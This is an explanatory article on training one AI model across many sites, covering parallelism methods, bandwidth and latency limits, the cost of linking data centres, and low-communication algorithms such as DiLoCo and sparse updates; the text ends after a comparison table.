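# Decentralised AI Training: Compute, Latency and Security in Distributed and Federated Learning

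## What does it mean to train one model in many places?

Decentralised training means training one AI model on machines in many places, such as data centres in different states, hospitals that keep their own patient records, or homes with gaming computers. Models are usually trained in a single data centre, where thousands of chips sit close together on very fast cables and exchange results many times a minute. Companies, hospitals and volunteers have different reasons for decentralising, but their machines must all keep exchanging results over a network that is slow, sometimes unreliable, and in some cases full of unvetted participants.

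### One training step

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The procedure is divided into layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own share of the parameters and passes the result on.

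Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, by the AI company Hugging Face, divides each step into three parts. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model and measure the error in its predictions. In the backward pass, they work back from that error through the layers to compute the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how to change the model to reduce its error on this batch. Then a rule called the optimiser uses the gradient to adjust every parameter. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of past gradients and one of their squares, so it needs a good deal of memory beyond the model itself.

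Batches for recent language models run from about 4 million to 60 million tokens. Very large batches give more accurate gradients than small ones but make less use of each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million. That took about 235,000 steps, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Each step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, so different sites cannot run different steps at the same time. They can share the work within a step, but must combine their results before the next one starts.

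The amount of that work has a standard unit, the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much. That gives a rule of thumb for a whole training run:

$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

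For Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This example comes from *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers. A Google chip used in the chapter can do at most 4.59 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At a realistic half of that speed, one chip would take about 870 years to train the model, and some 18,800 chips would take 17 days. So even a model of moderate size by current standards needs thousands of chips, and the practical question is how to divide each training step among them.

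### Two ways to divide a step

Call each participant in a run a node: a single machine, a group of chips, or a whole data centre that acts as a unit. In data parallelism, every node holds the whole model and works on a different share of the batch. Each node computes a gradient on its own share, the nodes average their gradients, and each node applies the same change to its own copy of the model. Combining the nodes' results into one change in this way is aggregation. With *K* nodes and equal shares, the average

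$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k$$

is the same gradient that one enormous machine would have computed on the whole batch. Apart from rounding, then, plain data parallelism costs nothing in the quality of the model. Its price is the traffic.

In pipeline parallelism, each node holds only some of the model's layers. The first node runs the text through its layers and sends the intermediate results, or activations, to the second node, which runs them through its own layers, and so on. The last node measures the error, and the backward pass then goes through the nodes in reverse order. Engineers keep the nodes busy by splitting each batch into microbatches, so the first node can start on the second microbatch while the second node is still working on the first.

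A small example shows what each method sends over the network. Two nodes train a model with 8 billion parameters in 32 layers. Its activations are 4,096 numbers per token, and every number takes 2 bytes.

- With data parallelism, each node sends the other its gradient once per step: 8 billion numbers, or 16 gigabytes. The size is the same whether the node has just processed one page of text or a whole library.
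- With pipeline parallelism, the first node holds layers 1 to 16 and the second holds layers 17 to 32. For a microbatch of 4,096 tokens, the first node sends 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, about 34 megabytes. The second node later returns a message of equal size, which tells the first how the error depends on each of those activations.

The pipeline sends 34 megabytes each way with every microbatch, while data parallelism exchanges 16 gigabytes of gradients once per step. After about 2 million tokens, the pipeline's link has carried as much in each direction as that single exchange, and real batches are larger. The pipeline also needs hundreds of messages per step instead of one round of exchange.

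Memory, however, favours the pipeline. Hugging Face estimates about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradient and Adam's running averages, so a data-parallel node in this example needs 128 gigabytes before it has processed any text. Each pipeline node needs 64, while Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes. Someone with one good graphics card can therefore join a pipeline to train a model too large for the card to hold.

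Tensor parallelism, another way to divide the work, splits the matrix multiplications inside each layer. Because the chips must then exchange data at every layer, engineers normally confine it to a single server. Large runs combine several methods. Meta used four at once to train Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips. Fewer methods are practical over ordinary internet links. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) use only data and pipeline parallelism in *Agora*, a system for training across volunteers' machines, and they had to change both so that neither holds up the computation. A data centre can also use every kind of parallelism internally and still act as a single data-parallel node in a run that spans several data centres.

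### Who owns the machines, and who trusts whom

Much of the difficulty depends on who takes part, which the technique leaves largely open. Trust is simplest when one company links its own data centres, because it owns every machine, holds all the training data and can copy that data to any site. All the nodes follow the same instructions, and the security problem is the familiar one of keeping outsiders out.

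Companies train one model in many places mainly because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. The largest training runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*; a large nuclear reactor produces about one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* lists 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity near each. Enough of them together could power a 10-gigawatt run, but none could alone. In October 2025 Microsoft opened a data centre in Atlanta with a dedicated fibre-optic link to a sister site in Wisconsin. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reasons for building so far apart. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the company can also use the network to move other jobs between sites, such as fine-tuning and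 generating synthetic data.

Google also wants to use idle chips wherever they are and to mix older chips with newer ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents this as one purpose of its method, which lets sites exchange results far less often. A single campus is still easier to run, since long links add points of failure. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest sites they can get power for and to link them only when they must.

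In federated learning, the data stays with its owners and only model updates leave. An update is a gradient, or the difference between a node's model before and after several local training steps. The nodes might be a few hospitals with their own servers or a great many phones, and the data owners usually own the machines as well. A coordinator combines the updates and sends the improved model back to the nodes. The best-known method, federated averaging, combines them by taking a weighted average.

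The participants are unwilling or legally unable to show their data to the coordinator or to each other, so the coordinator has to accept updates computed from data it cannot inspect. They accept this because the data would otherwise be out of reach. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give private conversations, car telemetry and security-camera recordings as examples, and add that countries could cooperate on a model while each keeps its data within its own borders. Organisations that fine-tune a model together, meaning that they train an existing model further for particular tasks, also have their own goals, which *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists as a complication alongside privacy and data governance. A hospital, for example, wants a model that works for its own patients, which may not be the model that works best on average.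 Keeping the data at home also does not make it private, because an update is computed from the data and can carry traces of it.

The most demanding setting is training among strangers who pool their machines over the internet. Individuals, universities and small firms own the hardware. The training data is usually public web text, so it needs little privacy protection. But the participants have no prior reason to trust one another, and a newcomer may have a slow connection, drop out in the middle of a step, or deliberately send bad results. In the public run that Avraham and colleagues report, 330 nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards, joined and left over 40 days. Each node held only one slice of the model so that no contributor could obtain all of it.

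The main attraction of training one model in many places is access to more compute. At the end of 2025 Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centres held about 300,000 each, which is under 2 per cent of the total. Most of the rest is busy or unavailable, and Epoch AI thinks volunteers could supply only a fraction of it. Kryś and colleagues also describe a political aim of counterbalancing the few companies that can afford the biggest clusters.

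How much strangers have to trust each other varies from run to run. *Covenant-72B* (2026) distinguishes runs that anyone may join from runs such as INTELLECT-1, where the organisers approved the participants beforehand. The Agora run was open to the public, but a gatekeeper service still checked each arriving node's software and assigned it a place. Some projects fall between the settings. For example, universities that lend each other idle chips to train on public text are separate owners but not strangers, and they have no secret data to protect.

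Writers use these terms differently. Kryś and colleagues call the one-company case "distributed" and keep "decentralised" for community runs without a central coordinator, while Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for both. Below, decentralised training means any run on machines in many places, and an open run is one whose machines belong to parties who need not trust each other.

### Two meanings of "inference"

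People who build AI systems use "inference" to mean running a trained model to get outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question. Security researchers use the word in its older statistical sense of drawing conclusions from evidence, so an "inference attack" is an attempt to deduce something about private training data, such as whether a certain patient's record was in it. A single paper on federated learning can use both senses. From here on, "inference" means running a model, and "privacy attack" means deducing private facts from updates or from a finished model.

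### Compute, communication and security

Every decentralised run faces problems of compute, communication and security. The compute problem is gathering enough chips and keeping them busy when some are slow and others drop out. Communication depends on a link's bandwidth, which is how much data it carries per second, and its latency, which is how long even a tiny message takes to arrive. Laying more fibre adds bandwidth, but the speed of light sets a minimum latency between distant sites such as Wisconsin and Atlanta. The security problem is that participants may poison the model by deliberately sending bad data or updates to damage or steer it, and people who see the updates may use them to attack a participant's privacy.

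Easing one constraint in decentralised training tends to worsen another. Nodes that exchange updates less often save bandwidth, but their copies of the model drift apart, and the run may need more computation to reach the same quality. Repeating an unknown participant's work to check it uses chips that could have been training. Encryption that hides each hospital's update from the coordinator protects patients, but it also hides poisoned updates from the only party in a position to notice them.

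## Why do bandwidth and latency limit training across sites?

Nodes have to finish exchanging results before they can start the next training step, and a simple cost model adds that wait to the computing time. For one round, meaning a stretch of computing followed by one exchange,

$$T_{\text{round}} = T_{\text{compute}} + \frac{D}{B} + L$$

where *D* is the data a node sends and receives, *B* is the bandwidth of its link and *L* is the latency. Utilisation is the share of the round that the chips spend computing:

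$$U = \frac{T_{\text{compute}}}{T_{\text{round}}}$$

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet. According to Epoch AI, the nodes computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7, so utilisation was 84 per cent of each 45-minute round. Doubling the number of nodes would have halved the text each one had to process, but every node would still have sent an update of the same size. The round would have shrunk to 26 minutes, and utilisation would have fallen to 73 per cent.

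Adding compute time to communication time gives the worst case, because nodes can do both at once. The backward pass reaches the last layer first, so a node can send that layer's gradient while it works on the others. With perfect overlap, a round takes only as long as the slower of computing and sending. But once sending takes longer than computing, the chips have to wait, however the work is scheduled. Microsoft built its private network between sites to avoid this, since one slow part of a synchronous run leaves all the other chips idle.

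### What each method sends, and how often

Network speeds are measured in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps) is 7.5 megabytes per second. A good office connection might carry 10 gigabits per second (Gbps). Suppose both connections have a latency of 100 milliseconds, and two nodes use them to train the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example.

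| | One gradient (16 GB) | One pipeline message (34 MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Sending time at 60 Mbps | 36 minutes | 4.5 seconds |
| Sending time at 10 Gbps | 13 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Latency | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds |

For data parallelism, the time needed to exchange data depends almost entirely on bandwidth. Even on the office connection, latency adds less than 1 per cent to that time, and the nodes incur it only about once per step.

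Pipeline parallelism is sensitive to both bandwidth and latency. On the home connection, most of each message's transfer time is spent sending the data, while on the office connection the latency is almost four times the sending time. These delays recur for each of the roughly 1,000 microbatches in a batch of 4 million tokens, once in each direction. If the nodes sat idle while waiting for each message, latency alone would add over three minutes per step. Real pipelines avoid most of that delay by keeping several microbatches in flight, so that nodes can compute while messages travel, but any delay that does not overlap with computation holds up the whole step.

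Whether data parallelism or pipeline parallelism works better over a low-bandwidth link therefore depends on the model and the batch size. In *ScaleAcross Explorer*, Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta on clusters whose connecting links they could slow down. They trained a 17-billion-parameter model on 64 H100 chips, using one method or the other across the slow link. At the tightest setting, where the link carried a sixteenth of the traffic the chips could generate, data parallelism was 28 per cent faster with batches of 176 text sequences. The gap closed when they halved the batch. With still smaller batches, pipeline parallelism was faster because it had fewer microbatches to send, while the gradient stayed the same size.

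The result also reversed for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer holds many blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Adding experts enlarges the gradient but not the activations. With 128 experts and the tightest link, the pipeline was 49 per cent faster. Meta's engineers put data parallelism between buildings for their own runs on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings, which began with Llama 4. Only 11 per cent of the traffic in those runs crosses between buildings.

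### Training over a home connection

Volunteers' connections are far thinner than any link in Meta's tests. Epoch AI worked out what would happen if nodes with 60 Mbps uploads trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 with plain data parallelism. Each node sends and receives one 32-bit number for each of 671 billion parameters:

$$\frac{2 \times 671 \times 10^{9} \times 32 \text{ bits}}{60 \times 10^{6} \text{ bits per second}} \approx 716{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 8 \text{ days}$$

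At 8 days each, the 235,000 synchronisations in a run of that length would take about 5,000 years, not counting computation. These assumptions are slightly pessimistic. Using 16-bit numbers would halve the time, and a connection that carried 60 Mbps in both directions at once would halve it again, but the run would still take more than a thousand years.

Epoch AI also ran the sum the other way, to find the largest model that such nodes could synchronise in ten minutes:

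$$\frac{600 \text{ seconds} \times 60 \times 10^{6} \text{ bits per second}}{2 \times 32 \text{ bits}} \approx 560 \text{ million parameters}$$

Epoch AI rounds this to 600 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3. Ten minutes per exchange is a generous allowance if nodes synchronise at every step, because 235,000 exchanges would then take four and a half years. Volunteers can train large models only if they synchronise much less often, send much smaller updates, or both.

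### The delay that more bandwidth cannot remove

Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, taking about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so distance alone sets a minimum delay.

| Length of fibre | One way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 0.5 ms | 1 ms |
| 1,000 km | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| 10,000 km | 50 ms | 100 ms |

Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, so a message takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel between them through glass fibre, and longer if the cable takes a detour. In Meta's runs, 99 per cent of messages between buildings arrived within 85 microseconds. Adding fibres increases bandwidth but doesn't reduce latency. Hollow fibre, which carries light through air instead of glass, can cut the delay by about a third at most.

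Latency can also stop a sender from using its full bandwidth. If it waits for each message to arrive before sending the next, its speed cannot exceed the message size divided by the latency. For a 34-megabyte pipeline message over 1,000 km, that limit is about 54 Gbps, however fast the link. The limit for a 16-gigabyte gradient is nearly 500 times as high, which is one reason data parallelism tolerates distance. A sender can instead keep many messages in transit at once, but network hardware limits how many. Li and colleagues describe an Nvidia network card that can track only 2 megabytes of unconfirmed data per connection when packets take different routes. At a latency of 1 millisecond, that card manages 16 Gbps per connection, so engineers have to open many connections in parallel.

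Lost packets slow training more over long distances, because the sender needs at least another round trip to replace them. Li and colleagues simulated a 100,000-chip run and raised the latency between buildings from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond. When no packets were lost, each step took 7 per cent longer with data parallelism between the buildings and 10 per cent longer with a pipeline. When the link lost one packet in 5,000, the increases were 30 and 93 per cent respectively.

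Data parallelism no longer tolerates distance if too many chips communicate directly over the long link. In another of their simulations, 1,024 chips passed small pieces of the gradient around a ring spanning two buildings, with 62 such exchanges per step, and latency hurt data parallelism more than it hurt the pipeline. Averaging within each building first means only a few chips communicate over the long link. This reduces the number of long-distance exchanges without changing the result, but it takes more memory on the chips that do the averaging.

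Tensor parallelism is impractical at these distances. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of a model with 120 layers and two matrix multiplications per layer, which needs 480 exchanges for each forward and backward pass. At 9 microseconds each, a plausible figure inside a data centre, the exchanges add about 4 milliseconds of waiting per step. Over 10,000 km they would add 24 seconds per step, or 65 days over a run of 235,000 steps. Developers can overcome a bandwidth limit by buying more links or accepting lower utilisation, but they can only reduce the effect of latency by making the chips wait for each other less often, for instance by taking fewer steps with larger batches.

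### What it would cost to link 23 sites

A company that owns all its sites can buy the bandwidth it needs. Epoch AI tested this on its hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. It assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. Each batch would hold 1.1 billion tokens, about the largest Epoch AI thought would still be useful, so the run would take 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Epoch AI allowed each synchronisation 5 per cent of that time, or about 250 milliseconds, so the run would last only 5 days longer even if synchronisation did not overlap with computation.

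The sites would form a ring of 4,800 km of fibre, which light would take 24 milliseconds to travel. Pieces of the gradient would travel both ways around the ring and be summed as they went, so each link would carry about one full gradient in each direction. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 1.15 petabits. Links of 6 petabits per second (Pbps) would carry it in about 190 milliseconds, and latency would bring the exchange to about 220. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, but Epoch AI found the network surprisingly cheap. Burying the fibre would cost about $290 million and the switches another $120 million. The $410 million total is less than 1 per cent of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, excluding chips.

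This estimate is optimistic in two ways. Its published list of costs covers digging, fibre and switches, but not the optical transceivers that put the signal on the fibre, and each link would need about 7,500 of them at each end. Including them probably would not change the conclusion, since a network ten times as expensive would still cost under 5 per cent as much as the buildings. The estimate also assumes that the links are almost free of errors, which matters more. Epoch AI expects about one lost packet per synchronisation. Its sites are on average some 200 km apart, which gives each link a latency of 1 millisecond. In simulations at that latency, Li and colleagues found that steps slowed by 30 per cent when one packet in 5,000 was lost. They used a different model and an older recovery method that resends everything after a lost packet, so the figure does not carry over directly. Still,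 losses at that rate could exceed the 5 per cent allowance several times over.

Even with cheap fibre, Epoch AI sees good reasons to build bigger single sites first. Saving copies of the model, scheduling work and recovering from failures are all harder across 23 sites, and each site must get its own permits and find its own skilled workers. A single site can also run any future training method that works over long links, as well as methods that need too much communication to be split across sites. Growth so far fits this view, with the computing capacity of the largest single site doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

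Limited power could end that trend. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the US grid take over 55 months, and even the strongest US transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Above 10 gigawatts, Epoch AI expects companies to link several sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

### Scale-across links in 2026

The industry now calls such networks "scale-across", a term that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used in 2025 to distinguish them from adding chips within a rack or a building. Some large models had already been trained this way. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* lists Google's first Gemini models, which used data parallelism across several sites, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used several clusters.

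According to an estimate in *AI boom reshapes optical networking as hyperscaler spending accelerates* (Tomás, 2026), spending on optical equipment for links between data centres rose 40 per cent in 2025 and should rise another 40 per cent in 2026. Microsoft says it has dedicated 120,000 miles of fibre to its AI network, some of it new and some bought years ago for other purposes. One of its executives put the network's capacity at up to 400 terabits per second (Tbps) in 2025. These are the company's own figures, and the network's total capacity does not show how fast any two sites can exchange data.

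Internet2, a network operator for American universities, reports that it linked two data centres 300 km apart at 57.6 Tbps over one pair of fibres (Deaton, *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research*). It built the network with an industry member and plans to extend it to five sites over 3,400 km.

The cloud company WhiteFiber sells a shorter but faster link. In July 2026 it announced that it had joined two data centres over 83 km of fibre at 111 Tbps, with a guaranteed round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the product went on the market in October with 136 Tbps over 12 strands of fibre. These are all the vendor's figures, but at least the latency is plausible, because light needs 0.83 milliseconds to travel 83 km and back through glass, which leaves 8 per cent of the round trip for the equipment, as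 the company says.

At 136 Tbps, the DeepSeek-V3 exchange that takes 8 days over a home connection would take about a third of a second, and all 235,000 exchanges would take less than a day. A link like this therefore removes most of the problem for plain data parallelism between two sites. WhiteFiber's description of the two sites as a single cluster with no latency penalty is harder to accept. Each chip at Microsoft's newest sites has an 800 Gbps connection to the others, so 170 such chips could fill WhiteFiber's link, and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds is far too slow for tensor parallelism. WhiteFiber's announcement gives no speed for a training run across the link.

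A few hundred volunteers scattered over several continents cannot buy such a link, because it needs fibre between two known buildings and someone willing to pay for equipment at both ends. They have to keep their 60 Mbps connections and send less data.

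## How can sites exchange less data and still train one good model?

Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained over ordinary internet connections. The nodes training it saved bandwidth by exchanging updates once every 30 steps and compressing each update about 146-fold. Together, these methods cut traffic per step by a factor of about 4,400 compared with sending full 32-bit gradients at every step. Both methods change how the model learns, so they can reduce its quality.

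### Local steps and a second optimiser

Most work on reducing how often nodes synchronise builds on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). With *K* nodes, one round runs as follows.

1. Every node starts from the same shared parameters, *θ*.
2. Each node trains alone for *H* local steps on its own share of the data. It uses AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and ends with its own parameters, *θᵢ* for node *i*.
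3. Each node subtracts its end point from its starting point, and the nodes average these differences:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\theta - \theta_i\right)$$

4. A second optimiser, the outer optimiser, treats the averaged difference as if it were a gradient and uses it to change the shared parameters:

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + \Delta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,(\Delta + \beta m)$$

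Here *m* is the momentum, a running total of past differences in which older ones shrink by a factor *β* each round. The outer learning rate, *α*, sets the size of the change. Momentum moves the model further in directions on which successive rounds agree. Without momentum, and with *α* set to 1, the last step averages the nodes' parameters, which is federated averaging. If the nodes also take only one local step of plain gradient descent, the procedure becomes data parallelism.

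A DiLoCo update is as large as a gradient, but a node sends it only once every *H* steps, so traffic and latency delays both fall *H*-fold. Each node needs more memory because it must also store the last shared parameters and the outer momentum, which raises the number of model-sized arrays from three to five. Nodes can keep the two extra arrays in ordinary system memory, as they did in INTELLECT-1.

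Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo with eight nodes and a 150-million-parameter model, synchronising every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). A data-parallel run on the same amount of data reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as much. But that run used batches eight times the usual size, and models learn less per token from very large batches. A run with ordinary batches and eight times as many steps reached 14.72, though it took eight times as long. Raising *H* from 50 to 1,000 local steps increased perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

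### Why the copies drift apart

In plain data parallelism, every node computes its gradient at the same parameters, so the average is the exact gradient for the combined batch. With local steps, this holds only for the first step of a round. After that, each node computes gradients at its own parameters, and the copies move further apart with every step. Averaging them at the end of the round therefore gives a different model from the one joint training would have reached.

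A model with a single parameter *θ* shows the effect. Suppose node A's data gives an error of 3(*θ* − 1)² and node B's data gives (*θ* + 1)². If the nodes average their gradients at every step, they settle on *θ* = 0.5, where the combined error is 3, the lowest possible. If each node instead trains until its own error is zero before averaging, A ends at 1 and B at −1. Their average is 0, where the combined error is 4, and every later round ends at 0 again.

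In practice, nodes stop long before reaching such extremes. In pre-training, they usually also draw on the same pool of text, so their batches differ only by chance. Drift is worse when the nodes hold different kinds of data, as hospitals do.

### What drift costs in larger models and with more nodes

To measure the effect of exchanging less data, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on one, two, four and eight nodes. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, and the nodes synchronised every 30 steps. The researchers searched for the best batch size and learning rates for every combination of model size and node count, then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table shows how far the final loss (the logarithm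 of perplexity) was above or below that of data parallelism.

| Model size | 1 node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run |

The penalty grows with the number of nodes and shrinks as the model gets larger. In the one-node column, the node has no other node to synchronise with, but it still applies the outer optimiser every 30 steps, and that alone beat ordinary training at every model size. A comparison with data parallelism therefore mixes a gain from the outer optimiser with the harm from drift. For the 2.4-billion-parameter model, the penalty for splitting the work among eight nodes is the difference between −0.4 and +1.1, about 1.5 per cent.

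Charles and colleagues also varied *H* from 1 to 300. Synchronising at every step gave the worst results. Above *H* = 1, loss rose with *H*, but more slowly for larger models, which helps because they have the largest updates to send. In a simulation of a 405-billion-parameter model, data parallelism needed a link of about 127 Gbps to keep the chips computing half the time. With 100 local steps it needed 2 Gbps, and with 300 it needed 0.7 Gbps. The best outer learning rate depended on *H* and the number of nodes but barely on model size, so developers can tune it on a small model using less compute.

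The researchers summarised their results in a formula for the loss *L* of a model with *N* parameters on *K* nodes:

$$L \approx 19.2 \times N^{-0.0985} \times K^{0.0116}$$

Epoch AI reads the same study as showing that going from one node to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. The formula gives a similar factor, about 1.6. Eight nodes raise the loss by 2.4 per cent, and a model needs 1.28 times as many parameters to make up for that. Training tokens grow in step with parameters, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count. The losses measured for the 2.4-billion-parameter model imply a smaller factor, about 1.3.

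Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 nodes would need 6 times the compute of a centralised run. It calls this a naive extrapolation, which repeats the factor of 1.5 for every further eightfold increase in nodes, although the study stopped at eight. Some later results look worse. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) trained a 512-million-parameter model with DiLoCo and 50 local steps. Going from 8 nodes to 32 raised its loss by 4.3 per cent, where the formula predicts 1.6. Their model was small and their nodes synchronised less often, and both make drift worse, so the compute needed at 10,000 nodes could plausibly be well above or below sixfold.

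### Spreading the traffic over time

DiLoCo leaves the link between nodes idle during the local steps, then sends an update for the whole model at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronises them in turn. With two fragments and *H* = 100, the nodes exchange the first fragment at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the second at steps 150, 250 and so on. Each fragment still gets 100 local steps between exchanges, so the total traffic stays the same, but the peak is half as high.

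The nodes also keep training while a fragment is in transit. By the time the combined result arrives, a node's own copy has moved on by a few steps, so the node blends the two:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow a\,\theta_i + (1-a)\,\tilde{\theta}$$

Here *θ̃* is the newly synchronised fragment. Setting *a* to 1 would ignore the other nodes, setting it to 0 would discard the steps taken during the wait, and 0.5 mixes the local and synchronised parameters equally. In the researchers' simulations, streaming with overlap kept chips busy 95 per cent of the time on links of 1 to 5 Gbps, for models of 1 to 100 billion parameters. Data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbps to do the same.

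Training during an exchange is of limited use unless the exchange is split into fragments, because model quality suffers if nodes train for more than about five steps during it. In INTELLECT-1 a step took about 23 seconds, so five steps would cover less than two minutes of a seven-minute exchange. Splitting that exchange into 20 fragments would cut each transfer to about 21 seconds, short enough to fit within a single step.

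Fragments also seem to keep training stable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test of overlap without fragments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's error spiked whenever the nodes merged their results, and training broke down after about 900 steps. With the settings that Douillard and colleagues recommend, it broke down after about 500.

### Fewer bits for each number

Quantisation rounds the numbers in an update, which chips normally store in 32 or 16 bits, to a coarser scale that takes fewer bits. In INTELLECT-1, each node calculated the mean and standard deviation of a block of values and divided the range within six standard deviations of the mean into 256 equal buckets (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). It then sent only the 8-bit number of each value's bucket and a short table of each bucket's average value. This cut the messages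 to a quarter of their 32-bit size. Combined with exchanging updates only once every 100 local steps, it reduced traffic 400-fold.

Rounding errors build up if nodes add already-rounded numbers. The INTELLECT-1 nodes therefore converted each message back to 32 bits before adding it to their own values, and rounded the result only to send it on. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that rounding an update is also safer than rounding the model, because the update only records how far each parameter has moved.

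Nodes can use well under 8 bits for each value they send. Streaming DiLoCo uses 4, one for the sign and three for the rough size of the change, and Douillard and colleagues saw no drop in quality in models of up to about a billion parameters. Sarfi and colleagues found that 2 bits worked as well as 32 in their method, with a loss of 2.70 for both. With 1 bit the loss rose to 4.79, so the model had learned very little.

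### Sending only the largest changes

Nodes can also leave most of the values out of each update. In top-k sparsification, a node sends only the *k* largest values and their positions, and the other nodes treat the rest as zero. When Sarfi and colleagues sent about 3 per cent of the values, choosing the largest gave a loss of 2.70, while choosing at random gave a loss of 2.98.

With error feedback, each node stores whatever it did not send and adds it to its next update, so small changes eventually reach the other nodes instead of being lost. Suppose a node may send only one of two values, and its first update is 0.9 and 0.3. It sends 0.9 and stores 0.3. Its second update is 0.2 and 0.3. Adding the stored 0.3 raises the second value to 0.6, so the node sends 0.6 and stores 0.2. The second parameter has now received its full change, although the first 0.3 arrived one round late.

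DeMo, an optimiser from the company Nous Research, builds this idea into momentum. In ordinary data parallelism the nodes average their gradients and then update one common momentum. *DeMo* (2024) describes how each node instead keeps a momentum of its own:

$$M_i \leftarrow \beta M_i + (1-\beta)\,G_i$$

where *Gᵢ* is the node's own gradient. The node compresses this momentum, sends the most important part and subtracts what it has sent. What remains serves both as momentum and as the record of unsent changes. DeMo has no local steps, so the messages are tiny but the nodes still exchange them at every training step and incur the latency each time.

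### Combining local steps with sparse updates

DiLoCo's updates can also be sparsified, but Sarfi and colleagues found that quality fell sharply when nodes sent only a few per cent of the values and then applied the usual outer momentum, even with error feedback. They suspect that the momentum keeps pushing in the directions of the few large values that were sent, which then dominate later rounds.

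Their method, SparseLoCo, drops the shared outer momentum and lets each node's store of unsent changes, *eᵢ*, do its job. After *H* local steps, with *Δᵢ* as the node's own difference between start and end, each node computes

$$u_i = \beta e_i + \Delta_i$$

$$\hat{\Delta}_i = Q\big(\text{Top-}k(u_i)\big), \qquad e_i \leftarrow u_i - \hat{\Delta}_i$$

where Top-k keeps the largest values and *Q* rounds them to 2 bits. The nodes exchange these sparse messages, and each applies the average to the shared parameters:

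$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\hat{\Delta}_i$$

The store can replace momentum because it has almost the same formula. It adds up past differences, which fade by a factor *β* of 0.95, and loses only a few per cent of its entries each round. In tests with the 512-million-parameter model, DiLoCo had a loss of 2.760 with outer momentum and 2.868 without it. When each node kept its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of its entries every round, the loss was 2.761, so momentum still works with this kind of pruning.

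The table compares the methods on the same model, with eight nodes and 10 billion tokens. The last column is the size of one update times the number of exchanges.

| Method | Loss | One update | Exchanges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2.69 | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB |
| DiLoCo, *H* = 15 | 2.76 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB |
| DeMo, 0.8% of values | 2.83 | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB |
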